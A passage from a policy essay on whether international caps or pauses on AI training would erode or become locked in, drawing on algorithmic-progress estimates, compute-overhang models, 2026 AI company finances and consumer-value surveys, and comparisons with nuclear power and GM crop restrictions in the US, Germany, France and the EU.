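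The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds a yearly fall of 16 to 60 times among models from 2023 to 2025. That includes improvements developers make after initial training. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, covering initial training from 2012 to 2023, found about 3 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about 3 or 4 times. The research organisation Epoch AI cautions, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It adds that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

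The fastest rates probably overstate how quickly evasion gets easier, for two reasons. First, the research group MIT FutureTech reports in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that save more at larger scales, so a developer who stayed below a cap would benefit less from them. Second, small developers can catch up by training on the output of larger models, but under a cap there would be no larger models to learn from. The slower rates seem a better guide, but even at those rates a threshold loses a factor of 100 in only about four years.

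Restrictions on research could lengthen this period. If they halved the pace of progress, the threshold would last twice as long. A cap on training alone would probably not slow research much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered under caps of various sizes, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research, and Peter Barnett thinks some limits on research would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months.

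Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, which would help, but some might move to countries that refused to cooperate. If AI systems learned to do the research, rules for human researchers would be far less effective. Matthew Barnett objects that much research progress comes from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping it would mean policing what people ordinarily consider free speech. Limits on research could slow evasion, but they could also give universities and defenders of free speech a reason to oppose the whole restriction.

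### Compute overhang

In the working paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the compute overhang, the unused hardware that builds up during a pause. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training new models. In his scenario, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The same work takes 11.2 months after a one-year pause and 6.5 months after a two-year pause. A two-year pause would therefore delay the final result by only about 12.5 months.

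The same growth raises the reward for cheating. Gan considers a rival that is six months behind the leader when both countries pause. If the rival secretly resumes work at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, because it learns less from the leader as it gets closer. It needs 8.61 months if it starts after a year and 5.74 months if it starts after two. The visible gap stays the same, but the leader has less time to notice and respond.

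Gan then asks how long both countries would keep paying for inspections. In his example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time. It has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection is at least

0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 32%.

As the time available to detect a violation shrinks, inspectors have to work more intensively to keep the same chance of detecting it. After month 18.9, the inspections would cost each country more than it gained from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent any agreement.

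These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, and he says no evidence guides some of the most important ones. He also treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in his simulation the original leader still finishes first once it resumes work on schedule. The direction of the effect is more credible than the dates, but it also depends on hardware continuing to accumulate. If companies bought fewer chips because they expected a long pause, the overhang would grow more slowly.

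Overhang can also lead to lock-in, since governments that foresee the jump may keep extending a pause, as Matthew Barnett expects. Regulators would have much less time to test each new model once the pause ended, and every extension would shorten that time further.

These effects can occur together because different people decide whether to end a restriction and whether to obey it. A secret programme would benefit from the same jump that a cautious government fears. A ministry might therefore grow more reluctant to end a pause and renew it every year, while more and more developers ignored it.

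Governments could reduce the fear of lifting a pause by controlling the speed of the restart. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much computing power, so it could follow its original schedule with an eighth of that power rather than half, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. A legislature could end the pause but limit the share of computing power that developers use to make models more capable. Inspectors would then have to check how developers used their chips, which is harder than checking that all training had stopped.

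### Is it easier to pause early or late?

Because the pressure changes over time, a pause's prospects depend on when it starts. Katja Grace has argued for pausing AI as soon as possible. Michael Dickens adds in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Effective Altruism Forum, 13 July 2026) that an early pause would face less economic pressure. By human-level AI he means a system that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such a system would be so valuable that companies would lobby hard for permission to develop it further.

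Dickens gives several other reasons. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up work on more capable AI, probably by more, because capability is easier to measure. A small secret group with such a system might then do work that once needed a large team. Company leaders would have to give up guaranteed profits to avoid a disaster that might not happen, and he doubts they would judge the risk rationally. Human-level AI might also change society so much that earlier plans no longer worked. *Stop AI now*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also expresses doubt that company heads could stop at the critical moment.

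Charlie Guthmann, commenting on the post, raises the effect of AI companies going public. If pension funds and ordinary savers held shares in these companies, a pause could cause them an immediate and visible loss. That would be a reason to act before the companies go public.

Dickens himself counters that much of the public already dislikes AI and would dislike it more if it took people's jobs. Unemployment might then create enough support for a pause to outweigh the economic temptation, and he hopes it will. But displaced workers might prefer rules that protect their own occupations to a cap on AI training.

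People who favour waiting argue that AI is not yet catastrophically dangerous and that stronger models would help with safety research. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines the trade-off. Safety research may be more productive later and its results more relevant to the final models, but waiting leaves people exposed to earlier dangers. Carl Shulman also worried that an early voluntary pause might use up the chance of a more valuable one later.

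A trial pause might instead make the next one easier, because governments would already have inspectors and agreed procedures. But if the first pause had obvious costs and no obvious benefit, opponents would be better organised the second time.

Dickens's argument about temptation explains why an early pause would be easier to start, but not why it would be easier to keep in place. If governments paused before anyone had built human-level AI, they would withhold that AI and everything beyond it, whereas a later pause would let people keep using human-level AI. The early pause would therefore eventually forgo more value, though the loss would be less visible.

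The threshold calculation gives a clearer reason to start early. If efficiency improves at the same rate whatever governments do, a given threshold fails on the same date whether it takes effect now or in two years, so waiting only shortens the period of protection. If governments also restrict research, starting early delays the failure. Dickens adds in a footnote that an early pause may no longer be possible, because AI might reach human level before governments agree on the rules.

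### Designs against erosion and lock-in

Governments can reduce the pressure on a cap by letting people keep using existing models. Peter Barnett recommends this because it lowers both the material and the political burden of restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would still bar developers from training such models further with more than 10²³ operations, to keep them from turning an old model into a dangerous new one.

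A restriction on training that exempts the use of existing models works only while those models are safe enough to keep running. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, and they could not verify that every copy had been deleted. Governments also need a trusted way to distinguish ordinary use from secret training. Without one, they might have to switch off their chips, and the exemption would lose its economic benefit.

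The exemption also adds to the compute overhang. If millions of people keep using AI, companies have a reason to keep buying chips, many of which they could later use for training. A government that chose this design would reduce political pressure now but make the later jump in capabilities larger, unless it also limited hardware growth or controlled how training restarted.

Setting conditions in advance for lifting a restriction addresses lock-in more directly. A law might allow training to resume once a specified test reliably detects hidden aims. Developers could realistically meet such a standard, unlike the strict proof of safety that Matthew Barnett feared. However, lobbyists could still pressure whoever decides whether a model has passed.

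Nobody knows how long a condition will take to meet, which is its main weakness. Gan's second paper illustrates this with a scenario that limits monthly risk and promises to delay development by no more than 12 months. Without safety research, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Reducing the danger enough would take at least 17.2 months, even if developers devoted all their computing power to safety. They have 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could satisfy both the limit and the deadline. The government would then have to lift the restriction while the danger remained or keep it beyond the promised date.

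An expiry date settles that conflict by ending the restriction even if the danger remains. But a fixed end date can help against secret violations. In one version of Gan's example, a rival that starts cheating after month 31.8 of a 36-month pause has less than 4.2 months left, which is too little time to catch up before the leader resumes work. This works only if both countries believe the date will hold. If they expect an extension, cheating may still be worthwhile.

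The length of the pause also has to match how long the threshold stays useful. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Even if the computation needed fell by a factor of only 3 each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 over those five years. A fixed threshold could become nearly useless long before the pause expired, so governments would need either to restrict research or to review the threshold much more often than they renewed the agreement.

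A legislature could combine a date with a condition, but it would have to choose what happens if the evidence is unclear on that date. A restriction that ends unless assessors find that the danger remains would lapse if they could not tell, while one that continues until they find that the danger has passed could stay in place indefinitely.

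## How large AI's payoffs are and who receives them

The rival governments in Gan's account, the company heads in Dickens's and the dependent users in Peter Barnett's all oppose a pause because they expect AI to be worth a great deal. Economists' forecasts of that value range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to an economy many times its present size, and the benefits measurable in 2026 are near the bottom of that range.

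### The case for a manyfold rise in output

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked what would happen if AI could do most of the work that people do. They wrote the paper before co-writing the Mechanize essay with Matthew Barnett. They define explosive growth as a year's world output exceeding the previous peak by more than 30%, and they give three arguments for expecting it.

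A country can use its profits to build more factories but not to create more workers. If AI could replace workers, higher output would pay for more AI, which would raise output again and also speed up research. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output equals *AK*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *K* is capital, including the AI workforce. The model uses an estimate from the American economy to account for new ideas becoming harder to find over time. Growth still keeps accelerating as long as β is above 0.68, and economists often assume a value near 1.

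Another argument for explosive growth requires only cheap digital workers, with no new technology. On one central estimate of the computation a human brain performs, an equivalent AI worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, growth becomes explosive if the economy saves at least 20% of its output. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, the cost rises to $150,000 and the result no longer holds. If hardware prices then halved every two and a half years, the cost would fall back to $15,000 in a little over eight years, and the result would hold again.

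The last argument is about a single large jump. Suppose AI does some tasks at almost no cost, and everyone moves to the tasks that remain. If *f* is the share of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply, output is multiplied by *f*^((1−ρ)/ρ). Here ρ is negative, and the lower it is, the more the remaining tasks limit output.

| Share of tasks AI cannot do cheaply | Output multiplied by, if ρ = −1 | Output multiplied by, if ρ = −2 |
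|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 100 | 32 |

Erdil and Besiroglu give the hundredfold case as their example, and the other cases follow from the formula. They warn that nobody knows a plausible value for *f*, and that treating automated work as free exaggerates the result. If AI increased the work done on each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold. The gain might also come so slowly that no single year looked unusual.

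They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", and caution against much confidence in that figure.

### Why they expect regulation only to delay it

Erdil and Besiroglu think limits on large training runs, bans on AI in particular jobs and copyright rules that keep data from developers are unlikely to block explosive growth. To do so, the rules would have to hold across most of the world for several decades, even as better methods and cheaper chips made them easier to break. Breaking them would also be worth more than breaking restrictions on any recent invention, and could bring a military advantage. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than nuclear power regulation.

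They concede that visible AI failures could scare people into action. They also admit that there are few historical examples to learn from, since hardly any technology has had the potential to raise output tenfold.

The incentive they describe comes from AI that can replace labour across the economy. Until someone builds it, governments are motivated only by the benefits of present systems and by however much they believe the forecast. A finance minister who expects growth of 2% a year will not be swayed by a forecast of 30%. Their argument therefore applies more strongly to the later years of a restriction than to its first few.

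### The low estimates

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known source of low estimates. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), he combines evidence on which tasks AI can affect with estimates of how much it cuts their cost. If AI cut costs by 10% on tasks that made up 5% of the economy, for example, the total gain would be 0.5%. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists his 2025 estimates as a gain of 0.53% or 0.66% over a decade in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

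These figures are compatible with large gains on individual tasks, because the total gain stays small if those tasks are a small part of the economy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the usual gain at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a similar method and estimates a gain of about 20%, roughly thirty times Acemoglu's higher figure. It multiplies the share of tasks open to automation (19.9%) by the average productivity effect (175.1%) and labour's share of costs (57%). The estimate is so large mainly because of the productivity effect, which the paper extrapolates ten years ahead from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management, assuming that developers keep building larger models. The gain would be much smaller if the trend did not continue, or did not apply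 to work such as nursing and plumbing. The calculation also assumes that the mix of tasks in the economy stays fixed.

More recent theory has not settled the matter. Charles Jones argued in 2026 that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly, could prevent the acceleration that automating both production and research might otherwise bring. In the same year, Davidson and colleagues modelled a network of research fields in which runaway growth remains possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The dispute is largely about how soon an economy could move from the first row of the table above to the last.

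### What the accounts show in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to disclose its accounts to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* summarises them. OpenAI is still private, so its figures become public through leaks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) draws on a leaked investor presentation, and capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts from press reports. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* covers the main maker of AI chips. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up the data-centre spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

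| Measure | Amount | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Revenue $16.3 billion, operating loss $0.7 billion | Financial Express | Company filing, unaudited half-year |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Revenue $13.1 billion, operating loss $20.9 billion | capefearadvisors | Audited, but leaked |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | Revenue about $10 billion, operating loss $10.9 billion | PYMNTS | Leaked and unaudited |
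| Nvidia, quarter to October 2026 | Revenue $115.8 billion, net profit $65.3 billion | Tom's Hardware | Company results, unaudited |
| Four technology firms, 2026 | Capital spending of $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald | Company plans |

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times what it was a year earlier. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose because investors valued the company more highly, so the operating loss is a better measure of how the business performed.

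OpenAI's annualised revenue calls for more caution, because it extrapolates a year's revenue from a short period. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the October figure, about $50 billion, was $20 billion below what OpenAI had told investors a month earlier. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts it at the same level at the end of November, so growth had paused. Unnamed sources expect the company to use up $45 billion in cash over the year, according to *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (CNA, 2026).

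The planned capital spending equals about 2.5% of American national income, though some of it pays for sites abroad and some would have happened without AI. This spending is a cost, and it reflects what companies expect to earn rather than what anyone has gained. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. A year earlier, they brought in $36.4 billion more than they spent.

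Far more people use AI than pay for it. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI counts these users itself.

Anthropic says that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid it at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Evidence that these customers earn more by using AI is harder to find. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies. None planned to cut the AI budget and 73% of companies expected to raise it, yet many expected to wait years for a payoff. If a restriction threatened those plans, the firms would be defending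 their investment in AI more than any profit from it.

### What users gain beyond what they pay

Revenue excludes most of the benefit to people who use AI for free. To measure that benefit, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who refused at each price, they estimated that the tools were worth an average of $124.50 per user per month in March 2026. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

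Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a later total of $183 billion for July 2026. All the growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

Users differ greatly in how much they value chatbots. Half would have given up every chatbot for a month for about $11, or less than $140 a year, while 12% refused even $500. If each person in that 12% is counted at exactly $500, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average, nearly half of the total benefit. So over a hundred million people receive some benefit, but about 14 million of them receive a large part of the value. The second premise of the erosion argument therefore holds much better for the number of people who benefit than for the strength of their interest.

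The question was hypothetical, and people may answer differently when real money is involved. The respondents came from online surveys and may be keener on technology than most people. But the $500 ceiling lowers the total, and losing AI for a year might hurt more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month. The estimate also leaves out business profits and any harm to other people.

### How this compares with nuclear power and GM crops

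*Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a blog post about an earlier estimate of the same kind, puts US GDP in 2024 at about $29.3 trillion. The latest estimate of the consumer benefit is therefore about 0.6% of GDP.

Published estimates for the older technologies are smaller, though they measure different things. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that Germany's closure of nuclear plants after 2011 cost about $12 billion a year, or roughly 0.3% of national income. Over 70% of that was the value of lives lost to air pollution from the coal plants that ran instead, so the loss that appeared in household bills was much smaller. For GM crops, Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that European Union farmers lost between €443 million and €929 million a year, less than 0.01% of the Union's income, because they could not grow varieties already in use elsewhere.

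Both figures could be too low. The German figure covers the closure of working plants but not the savings engineers might have made with practice if they had kept building new ones, which nobody can observe. The European figure counts only farmers' margins on existing crops and leaves out crops that companies never developed. The German estimate also depends heavily on the value assigned to a human life.

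Even allowing for large errors in the estimates, AI's measured benefit to consumers is far larger than what European farmers lost. The difference from nuclear power is only about a factor of two, which is too small to rely on heavily when the estimates are this rough. Acemoglu's figure for a whole decade is also close to 0.6%. The argument that AI is too valuable to be treated like nuclear power depends on the forecasts of much larger gains. Cost may be only part of the reason the limits on these two technologies lasted.

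### What a cap on training would withhold

These figures measure all or part of AI's total value, but the pressure on a restriction comes from the value people forgo because of it. Suppose a country with a national income of $30 trillion bars any training run larger than those already completed and leaves existing models in use. On the first day, its people lose nothing because their chatbots still work. They keep a consumer benefit like the $183 billion a year in the United States, and it may grow as more people learn to use the tools.

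Under the cap, people miss out on the extra value of models that nobody has trained. This example assumes that larger models would have supplied half of AI's gains over the next ten years. The other half would still come from wider use of existing models and better methods below the cap. The even split is invented, and income is otherwise held constant to keep the arithmetic simple.

| AI's gain after ten years without a cap | Loss from the cap in the tenth year | Share of national income |
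|---|---|---|
| 0.66%, Acemoglu's higher figure | $99 billion | 0.33% |
| 20%, as in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | $3 trillion | 10% |
| 100%, a doubling of output | $15 trillion | 50% |

A minister who gave these outcomes chances of 70%, 25% and 5% would expect the cap to cost about $1.6 trillion in the tenth year. Nearly half of that comes from the doubling, which the minister considers unlikely. A colleague who was certain of the lowest figure would expect a cost of $99 billion, about the same share of income as the estimate for Germany's nuclear closures. The minister's estimate is about sixteen times the colleague's, though the two could agree about everything AI does today.

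The doubling that dominates the minister's calculation also depends on the most capable systems, which a precautionary cap exists to prevent. Someone who takes the doubling seriously has reason to take the danger seriously too. It would be inconsistent to count the full benefit of these systems against the cap while using today's chatbots to estimate the harm it prevents.

A ban on using AI would immediately take away the $183 billion, along with whatever firms had gained. A cap on training would instead lower share prices first, long before users noticed any loss, because share prices reflect expected future profits. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sale valued it at around $1.5 trillion. That is about 22 times its latest quarter's annualized revenue, so investors are paying mostly for growth that has not happened.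 If half of the valuation depended on larger models, a credible cap could remove $750 billion from it within days.

Some of that loss would reach ordinary savers, as Guthmann feared. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. A fund manager would notice the fall, though a saver with a small pension holding might not.

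### Who gains and who loses

The clearest profits so far have gone to the chip maker Nvidia, which earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, while OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses. According to the theory of lobbying, a chip maker with few rivals has a strong reason to want full repeal of a training cap, and Nvidia has the money to pursue it. More than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from the largest cloud companies. Those companies also rent computing power to developers, so a cap could leave them with expensive data centres and fewer customers.

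Developers make losses, but their owners and staff have become rich. Anthropic's seven co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and the sale was set to make thousands of people millionaires on paper. Their wealth depends on the company's future, which gives them a large and concentrated interest in what it is allowed to build.

A cap would spare developers the cost of ever larger training runs, but every competitor could eventually train a model up to the same limit, and customers would then have less reason to pay the leaders' prices. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that many large clients had no long-term contract.

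Firms that use AI save time, but they may not keep the benefit. If every accountancy firm can prepare a tax return in half the time, competition should pass much of the saving to clients through lower fees, though the clients may not know that AI is the reason.

The effect on workers depends on demand. Suppose AI allows 100 support staff to handle 25% more calls. The firm still needs all 100 if customers make 25% more calls, but only 80 if the number of calls stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both possibilities and adds that higher productivity may later create jobs in work that AI does not automate.

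Young people in exposed jobs are vulnerable in the second case because a firm can cut 20 posts without dismissing anyone, simply by not replacing people who leave. Experienced staff keep their jobs, while applicants are not hired and often cannot tell that AI was the reason. These applicants are also harder to organise than translators or radiologists, who already have associations, because they have no union or professional body at a firm that never employed them.

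Few users seem to expect such a loss. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, about 20% thought their job was very or somewhat likely to be automated, while 64% thought this was not too likely or not likely at all. Users who did lose work to an existing model would gain little from a cap on training, because that model would stay in use.

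## Why restrictions on nuclear power and GM crops lasted

The erosion argument can account for the restrictions on nuclear power and GM crops if they lasted because they cost so little. The estimated losses to Germany and to Europe's farmers are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since a cheap restriction may last for reasons unrelated to its cost. Knowing who bore the cost, what people could use instead and what happened when the cost rose helps test the explanation.

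### How safety rules made American reactors expensive

The US government never banned nuclear power. In 1971 a federal court ordered regulators to fully review each new plant's environmental effects. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators added many requirements for equipment, staff training and emergency planning. Some took effect while plants were half built, so builders had to redraw plans, replace finished work and pay interest for longer on money already spent.

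Delays could add billions of dollars in interest alone. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion at the start of each year for five years and borrows at 10%. When the plant opens, the utility owes $6.7 billion. If new requirements stretch the same $5 billion over ten years, it owes $8.8 billion, not counting any extra equipment.

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies held back, describes how regulations only got stricter, until new nuclear plants no longer made economic sense. The economist Robin Hanson, in an exchange on his blog, called nuclear energy "the classic example" of a change that opponents blocked indefinitely. A commenter, who had not checked the figures, objected that 94 reactors were operating in the United States and 57 in France. Hanson replied that nuclear energy's potential had been vastly larger. Both have a point, because American rules discouraged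 new plants but left most existing ones running.

Regulation was only one cause of the decline in reactor construction. Utilities began cancelling orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing much more slowly than they had forecast. In a 2020 study of American construction costs, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that expenses outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering and supervision, made up more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Some of that work was a response to new rules, so it is hard to say how much of the increase regulation caused.

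Cheap gas later hurt even plants built long before. Business Standard's *US to revive 3 shuttered nuclear plants to meet rising electricity demand* describes plants in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa that closed before their licences expired, largely because their electricity cost too much. Replacing the Iowa plant with wind and other cheaper sources was expected to save customers $300 million.

Substitutes like these also explain why the public put up with the rules. Suppose a lightly regulated reactor could sell electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour and a gas plant at 7 cents. If strict rules raise the reactor's price to 9 cents, the utility builds the gas plant instead, and its customers pay 1 cent more than they would have without the rules, rather than 3 cents more. Few people would campaign over 1 cent, and most would not know they were paying it. They might also breathe dirtier air,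 but they would be unlikely to blame a nuclear licensing rule.

The reply in defense of the erosion argument therefore works for the United States if it refers to the value lost by restricting nuclear power. Although electricity was worth a great deal, nuclear electricity was worth only a little more than electricity from other sources.

### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power long before 2011. A 2002 law limited the working lives of its reactors, and in late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended them by an average of 12 years. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Merkel suspended the extension for three months and took the oldest reactors off the grid. During those months the Greens won control of Baden-Württemberg, a state her party had governed for decades, and a commission she had appointed recommended leaving nuclear power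 within ten years. At the end of June, parliament voted by a large majority to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022.

Matthew Barnett uses Germany's nuclear moratorium as an example of a temporary pause that governments extend, but his account omits the 2002 phase-out law. The moratorium suspended a months-old extension of reactor lifetimes, and parliament then returned to something close to the 2002 schedule. The Fukushima accident had revived an old dispute, and the side that won in 2002 won again. A pause on AI without such a history might be easier to end.

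The reactors' owners faced large, concentrated losses, which should produce effective lobbying. They went to court, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation, but it did not lift the restriction.

Germany's phase-out faced a harder test in 2022, when Russia cut gas supplies and the price of gas, the main substitute for nuclear power, soared. Keeping the last three reactors had become much more valuable, but the government let them run only three and a half months past their deadline, closing them in April 2023. This is evidence against the view that a restriction gives way as its cost rises. It is weaker than it looks, because the reactors supplied only about 6% of Germany's electricity. The phase-out was also difficult to reverse by then, whatever voters wanted, because the operators had planned for closure and had not ordered new fuel.

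### Why France chose differently

France's restriction on nuclear power eroded within eight years. The country had little coal, oil or gas of its own, and after the oil crisis of 1973 its government ordered dozens of reactors. By 2015 they supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. That year parliament passed a law to reduce the share to half by 2025. In 2019 it postponed the target to 2035, and in 2023 it abolished the target, after only one plant had closed because of the restriction.

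Germany's restriction removed about as much electricity as France's would have. Cutting nuclear power's share from three-quarters to half meant replacing about a quarter of France's supply. Germany got a little over a fifth of its supply from reactors in 2010, and it used somewhat more electricity in total. The different outcomes therefore support the erosion argument less than France's much greater dependence on nuclear power first suggests.

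The value that counts politically is the value people believe they are giving up. France and Germany stood to lose much the same thing by giving up nuclear power, but they valued it very differently. French politicians treated the reactors as the source of the country's energy independence and as a major state industry. In Germany, a large movement had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, coal plants could fill the gap, and many voters wanted to pay for wind and solar power anyway.

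France also shows that building costs can rise without a hostile government. Its newest reactor, at Flamanville in Normandy, connected to the grid in 2024, twelve years late and at about four times its original budget.

### Who would have gained from GM crops in Europe

Under EU law, each GM crop needs its own approval before anyone may grow or sell it. In the late 1990s several governments began blocking new approvals, and since 2015 each country has been able to ban cultivation on its territory. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810, has been grown there on a significant scale.

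In *GMO foods and crops* (2010), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg explains that American agencies judge GM crops under the laws that cover other food and approve them if they pass the standard tests, while European authorities can refuse a crop because of uncertainty alone, without evidence of a risk. By 2001 the European Commission had summarised 81 EU-funded studies carried out over 15 years and concluded that GM plants had shown no new risks to health or the environment. The restrictions stayed, and some governments added to them. The magazine *Seed* reported that Germany banned MON810, a GM maize, just before sowing time and shortly after Luxembourg did, although scientific assessments at the European level had found its risks to be very small.

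These are clear signs of lock-in. The evidence of safety accumulated, the official scientific bodies accepted it and the restriction continued.

The main gains from GM crops would have gone to seed companies and some farmers. In rich countries, where patents protect the seeds, biotechnology and seed companies make large profits, according to Resources' *The benefits of genetically modified crops and the costs of inefficient regulation*. Farmers growing maize, soybeans and cotton save money on controlling weeds and insects, but Paarlberg points out that Europe has few such farmers and puts the share of Europeans who could benefit directly at less than 1%. For consumers, the food looked and tasted the same and was no more nutritious.

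Shoppers might have gained through lower prices, but not by much. Park and colleagues' highest estimate of European farmers' losses comes to less than €2 a year for each person in the EU. Even if competition had passed the full amount on as savings, shoppers would not have noticed the difference in a year's grocery bills.

Farmers did not always fight for the right to grow GM crops, either. Czech farmers could legally plant GM maize and grew small areas of it from 2005, but the area gradually fell to zero. iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou* attributes the decline to the administrative burden. The farmers evidently valued the extra yield less than the time they spent on the forms. By contrast, farmers in Brazil and India planted GM seeds before their governments had approved them.

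The EU never restricted imports of GM crops as strictly as their cultivation. Its livestock farmers depend on foreign soybeans, most of them genetically modified, and the EU approves many GM varieties for animal feed that hardly any European farmer may grow. Banning those imports would have raised the price of meat and milk, so the EU kept its strictest rules for cultivation, where they cost little. This is what the erosion argument would lead one to expect.

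According to a Wilson Center summary of one of his talks, Paarlberg said that Europe had twice lost disputes with the United States over food safety rules at the World Trade Organization, and both times had accepted trade penalties rather than change the rules. Small payoffs can explain why nobody pushed hard for change, but not why governments accepted penalties to avoid it. Part of the explanation is that the rules protected some farmers from competition and many voters disliked the technology.

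### The comparison with medicines

Paarlberg's best evidence that benefits influenced regulation comes from medicine. By 2006 the European Medicines Agency had approved 87 drugs made with genetically engineered bacteria or hamster cells, and clinical trials had linked many of them to a higher risk of heart disease, cancer or stomach illness. Nobody had documented a new risk from any approved GM crop, yet European regulators kept GM crops out. Paarlberg argues that they treated the two differently because fewer than 1% of Europeans stood to gain directly from the crops, while anyone could fall ill and need the drugs.

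This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment in either the nuclear or the GM case. The continent, years and basic methods were the same, so a general European fear of genetic engineering cannot explain the difference. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also notes that consumers who oppose GM crops have accepted synthetic insulin.

But the comparison does not really hold public attitudes constant. *What are the differences between GMO drugs and GMO foods*, published by the Genetic Literacy Project, which promotes biotechnology, cites a 2016 survey in which 68% of consumers accepted genetic engineering for human health and 49% in agriculture. The gap supports Paarlberg if people favour the medical use more because they can see its benefit, but not if they simply find altering food more disturbing than altering a drug.

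Other differences could matter as well:

- A patient takes a drug for a known illness, usually on a doctor's advice. A shopper may eat GM food unknowingly, and pollen from a GM field can reach a neighbour who wanted nothing to do with it.
- Different authorities made the decisions. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* describes how, after a 1962 American law, new drugs typically reached patients in Europe years earlier than in the United States. European leniency towards drugs therefore began before genetic engineering did.
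- Organic farmers and environmental groups campaigned against the crops. No comparable group stood to lose from better insulin.

The comparison has another limit that matters more for AI. Europe never placed a lasting ban on the medicines, so their success is evidence that a large benefit can discourage a government from imposing a restriction, but not that it will weaken one already in force.

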